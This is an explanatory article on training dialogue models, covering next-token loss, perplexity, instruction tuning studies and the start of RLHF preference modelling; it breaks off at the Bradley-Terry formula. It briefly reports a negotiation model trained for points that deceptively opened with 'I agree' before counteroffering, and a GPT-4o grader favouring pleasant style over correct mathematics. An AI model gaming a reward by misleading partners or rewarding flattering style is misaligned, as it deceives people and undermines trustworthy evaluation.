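# Training dialogue models to pursue conversational objectives with instruction tuning and human feedback

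## What next-word prediction gives a dialogue model, and what a conversational objective adds

A dialogue model is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most chatbots, customer-service agents and coaching apps now run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train such a model only to predict text, using a vast body of writing, and the result is a *base model*. They then train it further on example conversations and people's judgments of its replies, until it behaves roughly as they intend.

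A *conversational objective* is a goal the model should achieve or a rule it should follow in a conversation, as stated by its developer or user. Examples include finishing a restaurant booking, drawing out a client's reasons before offering an opinion, and keeping each reply to at most two sentences. Next-word prediction gives the model grammar, a great deal of knowledge and a wide range of ways to talk, but it does not supply the objective.

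### The next-token loss and perplexity

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce prediction with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully" something. Blue, green or clear would be likely continuations, and refrigerator would not. A language model puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary at each such point. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its parameters θ, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the quantity to minimize as

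$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where x is a text of T tokens from the training collection D, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is everything before it. The minus sign and the logarithm turn surprise into a cost. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

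Researchers usually report the result as *perplexity*. In *N-Grams and Language Models*, Singh (2024) defines it as the inverse probability of a test text, scaled for the text's length. Singh also describes it as a weighted average branching factor, which is effectively the number of continuations the model is choosing among. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of one would mean perfect prediction.

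Perplexity depends on the text and on how the vocabulary splits it, so it can only rank models on the same material. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained early neural chat models on IT helpdesk chats and film subtitles, reaching perplexities of 8 and 17, compared with 18 and 28 for older models that count word sequences. The neural models scored better on the helpdesk chats mostly because those chats are easier to predict than film subtitles.

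Next-word prediction takes no account of a conversation's purpose, so naming the wrong day in a booking confirmation adds no more to the loss than a badly guessed adverb of the same probability. Vinyals and Le wrote that their model optimized the wrong objective, because people converse for longer-term ends and to exchange information, not to predict the next step. Their helpdesk model still helped one user fix a faulty network connection. Its training transcripts came from people solving problems, and a model that imitates them reproduces some of their purposeful behavior along with their phrasing. But nothing else in its training directs it toward that purpose, and a model trained the same way on film subtitles gave its job as lawyer in one reply and doctor in the next.

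### What a base model does with a question

A base model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, in an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. This is correct prediction, because a question on its own often comes from a list of questions. Lambert also gives an example that starts with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The large base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind later steps add, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

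The base model had learned the name and put it first, but pretraining had not taught it to treat the words as a request and stop once it had answered. The prompt's wording can partly make up for this. Sebastian Raschka points out that a prompt ending in "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" looks like a common pattern on the web, so ordinary continuation yields "Paris". A demand for one exact data field and no other text is harder because the model has to obey several constraints at once, which pretraining does not specifically reward.

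How often a base model answers questions also depends on its training text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and had another model judge whether each response answered the question, well or badly, or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, but did so more often when a short preamble described a conversation between a user and an assistant. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already trained the models on questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes Qwen2.5's instruction-following to synthetic data in pretraining. So only some recent base models fit the textbook description of a model that rambles instead of answering. Researchers who start from Qwen2.5 may wrongly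 credit a later training step with teaching the model to answer.

A base model also has no fixed role in a conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions as stand-ins for human speakers. The base model needs only the transcript so far to write the human's next line, while the tuned version needs an explicit instruction to play the user. The helpful assistant is one of many speakers a base model can write for. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It takes a direction in the internal activity of two instruction-tuned models that is associated with their assistant character, and pushes the matching base models along it. This shifted the base models' descriptions of themselves toward helpful human types. The result suggests that later training selects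 and strengthens a character the model had already learned through prediction, and adds details such as being an AI.

### Why the likeliest reply is often a poor one

Suppose a hundred film characters are asked "How old are you?" Ten say "I don't know", and the other ninety give ages spread evenly over sixty possibilities. Each age appears only once or twice, so "I don't know" is the most probable reply even though most of them gave an age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes the general point that dull replies are more alike than interesting ones.

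Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found almost exactly this in a network trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. For the question about age, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and "Twenty-five" had −1.64, where closer to zero means more probable. Only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained the words "I don't know", which is a high rate for one phrase in so varied a collection. Their remedy changed how the system picked a reply. Instead of the reply T that was most probable given the message S, they looked for the one with the highest

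$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The second term lowers the score of replies that are probable whatever the other person said, and λ sets by how much. This made replies more varied but not more useful, since the formula still measures only how closely a reply fits the message.

A dialogue model trained on next-word prediction can have two faults. The first is picking the most probable reply, which developers can avoid by sampling from the model's probabilities instead. The second is that those probabilities describe what people tend to say, and no sampling method fixes this. If people on a careers forum mostly tell a stranger to follow their heart, a perfect predictor of that forum will mostly do the same.

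Current models still produce similar outputs, but the cause is now partly different. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used fourteen models to repeat an experiment in which different models converge on similar ideas, then removed the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation with a user. The outputs became much more diverse. Likelihood alone therefore cannot explain why current assistants sound alike; the chat format and the training that uses it also contribute.

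### Three early attempts

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to train a model to avoid dull replies. They had two simulated speakers converse and applied reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more probable when they earn a high score. A reply scored well if it made eight listed dull answers improbable as the next turn, did not repeat the speaker's previous turn, and fitted the context. Human judges compared whole simulated conversations with those of an earlier system built on the mutual-information formula above. They preferred the new system in 72 percent of cases and the earlier one in 12 percent. On single replies the split was only 40 to 36, so the benefit lay in how the conversation developed. Conversations also lasted longer, 4.48 turns against 2.68 for plain likelihood training, but that result deserves less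 weight because a list of eight dull phrases was used both in the reward and in the test for when a conversation had ended. Some simulated speakers still repeatedly asked each other's name and age. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good and that rewards from people would be better.

Negotiation has a built-in score. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two parties divide some books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the items, totalling ten points, and failure to agree earns nothing. A model trained to imitate 5,808 human negotiations wrote fluently but gave in too easily. Further training for points, against a fixed copy of the imitator, raised its average score against that copy from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3. It scored slightly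 better in the deals it closed, but it reached a deal in only 67 percent of negotiations, down from 77. People preferred no points to giving way, and training with the simulated partner had not prepared the model for that. When both sides learned at once, their language drifted away from human English, so the team froze one side and mixed in ordinary imitation training. Even then, perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect a different strategy and not worse English. Training for points more clearly harmed the models' conduct. They repeated the same demand in new words, and the highest-scoring version would open with "I agree" and then make a counteroffer, which annoyed its partners.

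Google's Meena was again trained only on prediction, but at a much larger scale. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 2.6 billion parameters on 40 billion words of social media conversation to minimize perplexity. Raters then marked each reply for whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Across versions of the model, perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the average of the two marks. The best version, with a perplexity of 10.2, scored 72 percent, while people scored 86 percent and the established chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot each scored 56 percent. A better method of selecting replies and a filter against repetition raised Meena's score to 79 percent.

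Meena is the best evidence that prediction can produce fluent dialogue, and it answers part of the complaint about dull replies. Its replies became more specific as perplexity fell, though nothing in the training penalized dullness. Much of the earlier dullness evidently came from weak models and from searching too hard for the most probable reply. When a network of this kind was asked why it liked the ocean, a search for high probability gave seven versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." among its top ten replies, and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean. Random sampling produced more varied replies, including a short story about moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. Choosing the most probable of 20 samples scored about ten points higher than taking a single sample, but choosing from 400 made replies less sensible.

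The raters judged only whether each reply made sense and was specific, which limits what that success shows. Volunteers and paid workers chatted about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns, with no task to complete, so a bot could do well on both questions without ever completing a booking. About a third of conversations with the unfiltered Meena contained repetition toward the end. When one user asked about travel, Meena repeatedly said it would love to go to Japan. The measure also did not cover empathy or deeper question answering, and Adiwardana and colleagues did not claim that the trend with perplexity would continue below the values they had reached.

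### Three kinds of objective

Bookings, sentence limits and gentle manners call for quite different evidence, and it pays to sort objectives by what would count as meeting them.

An *outcome goal* concerns the result of the conversation. The points in Lewis's negotiation game measure that result directly. For booking systems, Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, reports two standard rates that don't depend on how pleasant the replies were: Inform, the share of conversations in which the system offered something that matched the request, and Success, the share in which it also gave the details the user wanted.

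A *checkable rule* is one where anyone can tell from the text whether the model followed it, usually with a short program. For example, the 2016 system counted two turns as repetitive if they shared more than 80 percent of their words. Such tests are easy to run but make crude mistakes. The repetition test misses a reply that repeats a point in entirely different words, and the researchers acknowledged that their list of dull phrases produced both false alarms and misses.

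A *manner rule* specifies how the model should behave, and scoring it takes judgment. In Meena's evaluation, raters often disagreed even on simple questions. Five workers labeled each reply, and they agreed 76 percent of the time on whether it made sense and 66 percent on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero for chance agreement and one for full agreement, was 0.42 and 0.30 respectively. Averages over hundreds of replies can still separate two models reliably, but the labels on a single reply are weak evidence. Pilot studies had also found lower agreement on more subjective questions, and whether a challenge was gentle is surely more subjective than whether a reply makes sense.

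Suppose a university careers service sets up a chatbot and tells it to ask before advising, challenge gently, keep every reply to two sentences and end with a plan that the user chose. Researchers have audited a similar agent, built for career reflection, with real users. A nurse writes that the job has become unbearable and that a programming course starts next month. A base model might continue with the nurse's next paragraph, a second forum post, or a warm line about following one's dreams. All three are plausible text, and Meena's raters would probably approve the warm line.

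| Instruction | Kind | A possible score | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to two sentences | Checkable rule | Share of replies with at most two sentences | One sentence can run to eighty words |
| Ask before advising | Partly checkable, partly manner | Whether a question precedes the first advice, then a rater's view of the question | "How are you?" counts as a question |
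| Challenge gently | Manner rule | Several raters judge whether the reply questions an assumption, and how kindly | Raters may mistake agreement for gentleness |
| End with a plan the user chose | Outcome goal | Whether the last turns contain a plan, and whether the user says it is their own | A tired user may accept whatever the assistant proposed |

Adding the four scores into one number would be convenient but risky, because perfect brevity could then make up for a careers service conversation that ends with no plan. The 2016 system similarly combined its three rewards, with a weight of one half on coherence and one quarter on each of the other two, and its developers observed a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition. It would be safer to report the scores separately, or to count the other scores only if the conversation ends with a plan.

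The instructions can also come from different people. The company that trains a model builds some objectives into it for every use. A developer who deploys the model, here the careers service, writes others into the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The RLHF Book notes that providers now add instructions that rank above these. The user can set objectives too. If the nurse writes "just tell me whether to quit", that conflicts with the objective of asking first. Somebody has to decide whose instruction prevails before the scoring begins, because a score cannot settle it.

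### From base model to tested assistant

Developers usually train dialogue models in the steps below. Lambert describes the first three as the basic recipe for learning from human feedback, though developers skip, repeat and reorder steps.

1. Starting from a base model, developers apply *instruction tuning*: more next-token training, now on pairs of instructions and good responses. For the careers assistant these would include conversations in which an adviser asks first.
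2. Raters make *preference comparisons*, choosing the better of two replies to the same conversation, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) then trains the dialogue model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. The unit of feedback is now a whole reply, where instruction tuning worked token by token.
4. For outcome goals, developers can reward entire conversations, because no single reply contains the nurse's finished plan.
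5. The careers service states its own four instructions in the system prompt and relies on the earlier training to make the model follow them for as long as the conversation lasts.
6. Testers run the assistant against *simulated users*, language models that play the nurse, and afterward with real people. Lewis's negotiator averaged 7.1 points against its simulated partner and 4.3 against humans.

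## Instruction tuning with example dialogues

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on much less text that developers choose much more carefully. This is why it can turn a base model into an assistant with relatively little compute, and also why it cannot achieve some objectives.

### From conversations to training tokens

Developers first gather instructions paired with good responses, or whole conversations. People can write these examples, editors can adapt them from question-and-answer sites, or a stronger model can generate them. For the careers assistant, one example might contain the nurse's message about an unbearable job and an adviser's reply asking what changed at work.

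A program then puts each conversation into a *chat template*, a fixed format that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. In the template the RLHF Book explains, every message has a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. When someone uses the finished model, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model generates tokens until it produces the closing marker. The model learns when to end its message because it also trains on that closing marker.

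*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat template in which an empty pair of "thinking" markers makes the model reply at once, while an opening marker alone makes it write out its reasoning first. The customer-service version of the template puts the service policy and a list of functions the model may call in the system message.

The training loss is the pretraining loss with a mask:

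$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{t} m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask m_t is 1 for tokens in the assistant's messages and 0 for all others. The nurse's words still affect the prediction, because they are part of the preceding text x_{<t}, but the model is not trained to write them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a typical recent case, which uses 200,000 conversations, half of them synthetic chats, and computes the loss only on assistant responses.

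In a long conversation, developers can compute the training loss on every assistant message or only the last one. Using every message gets more training out of each transcript, but using only the last makes sense when the model shouldn't imitate the earlier replies, as when an adviser makes a mistake and then recovers. The loss mask can also give tokens a weight between 0 and 1. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish chat model, gives prompt tokens a weight of 0.2, citing earlier evidence that this works better than ignoring them.

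Instruction tuning adjusts the model in smaller steps than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. An exercise in The RLHF Book tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on No Robots, a collection of about ten thousand human-written examples. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

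### InstructDial: 48 tasks from 59 datasets

*InstructDial* (Gupta, Jiao and colleagues, 2022), the main study of this method on dialogue, converted 59 public dialogue datasets into 48 tasks, such as writing a reply, naming a speaker's intent, spotting toxic remarks and judging whether two negotiators had reached a deal. One conversation could serve several tasks. When a passenger reports a suitcase left on the London train, for example, the model receives separate instructions to name the intent (lost and found), summarize the conversation, and write a reply that starts with "Please describe".

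Every example had the same layout: a definition of the task, the conversation, any constraints such as a required phrase or a list of permitted answers, a closing prompt, and the correct output. The team wrote three to ten definitions and prompts for each task, assigned them at random, and used at most 5,000 examples per task.

A model can score well on instruction-tuning data while ignoring the instructions. If every training conversation about flights comes with a question about intent, the model can infer the task from the topic alone. Pairing the same conversation with different tasks partly prevents this. Gupta and colleagues also added two *meta-tasks*, which are exercises about the instructions themselves. In one, the model picks the instruction that connects a given input and output. In the other, it answers yes or no to whether a given instruction, input and output belong together.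 They also added a "none of the above" option to a tenth of the classification examples, and this was sometimes the right answer.

They started from two models already instruction-tuned on general language tasks but not on dialogue. Most results are for the smaller one, BART0, which has 406 million parameters. They held out six tasks for testing and removed related tasks from the training set. The table shows the percentage correct, except in the last row, which shows word overlap with a reference reply.

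| Held-out task | BART0 | Tuned on dialogue | Tuned without instructions | Tuned without meta-tasks | Tuned with 100 examples of each test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of four replies | 22.2 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 77.1 |
| Choose the answer to a conversational question | 58.5 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 52.0 | 69.1 |
| Name the relation between two people | 6.3 | 17.8 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 28.0 |
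| Judge whether evidence supports a reply | 33.7 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 43.0 |
| Begin a reply with a given phrase | 4.2 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 72.2 |
| Write a reply from background knowledge | 17.4 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 29.6 | 27.9 |

The model tuned without instructions did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four replies, even though it still saw the task's name and the answer options. The training therefore carried over to this task because of the instructions, and the meta-tasks accounted for 22 of the 67 points. On the "begins with" task, however, the model reached 50 percent without any worded instruction, evidently mostly because it saw the required phrase, labeled as such. When writing from background knowledge, the models without instructions or meta-tasks had slightly more overlap with the reference than the full version, although Gupta and colleagues write that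 leaving out instructions hurt on every task.

Tuning did little for some tasks. Accuracy at judging evidence was 35.6 percent, barely above the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among three possible verdicts. In other trials, neither the tuned nor the untuned models could fill in a missing turn or write a reply that ends with a given phrase, though a few examples of these tasks were enough to teach them. A model can copy an opening phrase and continue from there, but to end with a given phrase it must plan toward words it has not yet written. This is probably why tuning transferred to beginning a reply with a given phrase but not to ending with one. Accuracy at choosing an answer also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 52.5 to 75.0 percent.

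"Begins with" is a checkable rule in the previous section's terms, but the tuned model, which was very small by today's standards, still broke it in 44 percent of cases. The collection also covered persuasion and bargaining, but only as single steps, such as labeling a strategy or writing one turn that uses it. Nobody measured whether the other person donated or whether the deal was any good.

### What replaced the task collections

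Performance on the held-out tasks rose steeply up to 20 or 25 training tasks and then more slowly, which encouraged researchers to build larger and broader collections. InstructDial reformatted datasets built for other purposes, while current collections consist mostly of model-written conversations in the same form as those an assistant will have with users.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists the sizes of several datasets used for instruction tuning. The Tülu 3 mix has 939,000 records, kept after another model graded candidates for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million, and NVIDIA's largest release has over 40 million, though not all of them are for instruction tuning. A more recent NVIDIA dataset, which *TrajLong* (2026) uses, includes multi-turn customer-service conversations in which the assistant calls tools. Handling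 these conversations is much closer to a booking assistant's work than naming the intent of one sentence.

Many of the dialogues still open with prompts from real users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers generated open-ended conversations from heavily filtered prompts in WildChat, a collection of real user queries. Such multi-turn conversations made up 15 to 25 percent of the tuning mixture for one of their models.

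Some developers, apparently including Qwen's, put such examples into pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models whose synthetic pretraining text already contains instructions and answer formats. Comparison models of the same size, pretrained on web text, couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until after a separate tuning stage, and even then they scored 11 to 17 points lower. Whether a model counts as base or tuned therefore depends partly on which stage of training the developer puts such data in.

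### Style or ability

Researchers disagree about how much instruction tuning teaches. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Raters found its replies at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of 300 prompts. They also generally preferred it to the same base model tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

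LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and within three exchanges the model failed to follow the user in six of ten live chats. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations is a small sample, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It supports the view that the base model could already hold a conversation and only needed examples of when to do so. However, the labels only recorded whether each reply met the user's request, so these results don't measure whether the conversation as a whole achieved its purpose.

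Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same effect token by token. They generated replies with a tuned Llama 2 model, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7 percent of the tokens first and 92.2 percent in its top three. The remaining differences were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and became rarer later in the reply. Lin and colleagues then prompted the base model, without further training, using a list of rules and three example answers, a method they called URIAL. On their own test, this matched or beat some tuned models.

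The count of changed tokens understates the effect of tuning. The base model predicted each token from text the tuned model had already written, so it only had to continue a reply whose direction was already set. If the careers assistant opens with "What" instead of "You", the reply will probably ask a question rather than give advice, but the count records only one changed token.

The weakness of prompting is clearer on the second turn of a conversation. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of that gap comes from the finished model's training on human feedback. But when the researchers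 used the same examples either as a prompt or as training data, prompting and tuning did about equally well on the first turn, and tuning was clearly better on the second. Putting two-turn examples in the prompt raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official tuned version's 7.73.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer W converts these into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything in the base model except that last layer and trained a correction ΔW so that the scores

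$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The correction can change which words the model prefers but not how it processes the conversation. For Llama 2 it reproduced all of the tuned model's improvement on toxic and harmful requests, an average of 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness, and 58 percent of the gain in mathematics. In one example the corrected model laid out a shopping sum in the tuned model's orderly steps, then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894.

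*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) also finds that the hypothesis holds up worst in mathematics. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of new grade-school problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. As mathematics examples were added, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4 percent of comparisons and the mathematics version's in 0.24 percent. This should worry anyone who relies on preference scores, including those in the original LIMA study, because GPT-4o evidently favored a pleasant chat style even when the mathematics was wrong.

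Models that write out long reasoning don't fit the pattern Lin and colleagues found either. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that weren't trained to reason this way. The rate at which they disagreed on the next token fell to about 20 percent early in the response, then rose to around 30 percent. Size alone can't explain this, because a small reasoning model from the same family agreed with the large one throughout.

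By contrast, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that 1,000 examples were enough to bring a model to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview in reasoning, and concludes that the model already had the ability. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) have since separated the effects of form and content more clearly. They tuned a one-billion-parameter model on eight tiny addition problems, all with wrong answers, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to real problems. The model solved 69.3 percent of test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7 percent when it was first tuned on a full set of correct worked solutions and 35.0 percent when the tuning was skipped. The eight examples could have taught only the layout, and the rest came from reinforcement learning. This works when a program can check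 the answer. A program cannot check whether a reply is a gentle challenge, so wrong examples of one would be much harder to undo.

### Measuring how superficial it is

Part of the quarrel comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues never defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity of information. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length in bits of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches the target:

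$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

According to the hypothesis, this length is small for many useful tasks, even though a program without access to the model would have to be very long. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers built programs by compressing prompts, training examples and changes to the model's parameters. Program length therefore gives a common measure for URIAL's three examples and LIMA's thousand.

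The programs were short. On grade-school mathematics, the unmodified pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score of 68.5 percent. After its developers' own further training, programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. On this account, instruction tuning and the steps after it greatly shorten the program needed to reach an ability, and they also raise the best attainable scores.

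This answers Raghavendra and colleagues in part. Because the definition now includes the target score, a task can need little information for a decent score and a great deal for an excellent one, so both findings can be true. The drawback is that "superficial" becomes a matter of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which is most of what a developer pays for. The developers' further training had included the training data for both tests, which may explain some of the drop in length.

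Their experiments are more relevant to the careers assistant's two-sentence limit than to its other instructions, since IFEval scores only rules that code can check. Even a network with random parameters could reach 26.6 percent on IFEval with the best program they found, presumably because some rules are easy to satisfy by accident.

### Choosing the examples

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more examples, more varied ones and better ones. Zhou and colleagues compared these options on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than equally polished how-to articles from wikiHow. Removing the quality filter lowered the score by half a point, and sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not improve it. But Raghavendra and colleagues measured correct answers instead of general helpfulness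 and found that more data steadily improved results. A few varied examples may be enough to teach tone and format, while a skill such as working out a user's eligibility for a course needs many more.

Covering a wide range of situations in a large dataset takes planning. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes about 3.16 million training examples for a model small enough to run on a phone. Its developers sorted them into 1,511 categories so that they could see gaps and fill them with synthetic data. More simply, the RLHF Book says the best prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. For the careers service, that would mean including users who want an answer at once, users who want sympathy and users who have already resigned, rather than writing a thousand versions of the nurse example.

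Developers now mostly use examples written by models rather than people. Small human-written datasets such as No Robots were the leading ones shortly after ChatGPT appeared, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Developers can also generate synthetic data to correct a model's known faults. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers trained a preliminary model, identified the decisions where it tended to go wrong when attempting tasks, and generated corrected actions for similar situations. They then trained the final model on these corrections and on complete successful attempts.

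Example dialogues can also teach unintended behavior. In the training examples for ufakzeka-1, the developers wrote out arithmetic step by step, then changed the examples so that the final answer copied the last number in the working. The model learned to treat the working as optional, so they reversed the change.

### What imitation leaves out

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training after pretraining, says that imitation can teach a model anything an expert can demonstrate, but not what an expert can only judge, and that the model can at best become as good as its demonstrator. This limit is somewhat looser in practice, because a developer who samples several replies and keeps only the best can train a model that beats the demonstrator's average. The model still never sees the rejected replies or learns why they were rejected.

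The supervised loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the example reply, so it does not distinguish harmless alternatives from reckless ones. Suppose the example reply to the nurse is "What has changed at work?", and two models both give it a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on "How long have you felt this way?", and the other puts it on "Hand in your notice today." Both have a loss of −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Other examples may discourage the reckless reply indirectly, by showing advisers who ask first in similar situations. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that if the demonstrations contain no instance of the desired behavior, the supervised loss gives the model no means of discovering it.

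Imitation training also doesn't account for the effects of a reply. The user's next message in a training transcript is fixed and responds to what the human adviser said, so the transcript doesn't show how the user would have reacted if the model had asked something else. Training gives each token equal weight, whether it belongs to a question that got the user talking or one that the user politely ignored. This may be one reason why a model that imitated persuasive dialogues gained little persuasive power. Developers can keep only the conversations that ended well, but the model then learns to imitate every turn in them, including those that nearly ruined the outcome. To learn that one plausible reply is worse than another, the model needs someone to compare them. OpenAI added such comparisons to instruction tuning in its 2022 model InstructGPT.

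## Collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning

Choosing the better of two replies is often easier than writing a good one. RLHF collects these choices, fits a reward model to them, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the dialogue model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, which was later extended to text summarization. In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published work on an assistant trained this way.

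### Who compares the replies, and by what standard

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what each user wanted. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluation it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

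Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn and continued with the one they chose. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, and the team discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but workers often chose replies with broken web links.

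OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. These figures come from different tasks and different pairs of people, so they don't prove that written instructions made the difference. Still, a careers service that only asks "which reply is better?" will get each rater's own idea of good advice. A usable guideline would specify that raters choose the reply that asks about the person's reasons before proposing anything and, if both replies do, the one whose question follows from what the person wrote.

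### Turning choices into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every reply, including replies no rater has seen. Developers get it from the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that assumes each reply y to a conversation x has a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ then depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

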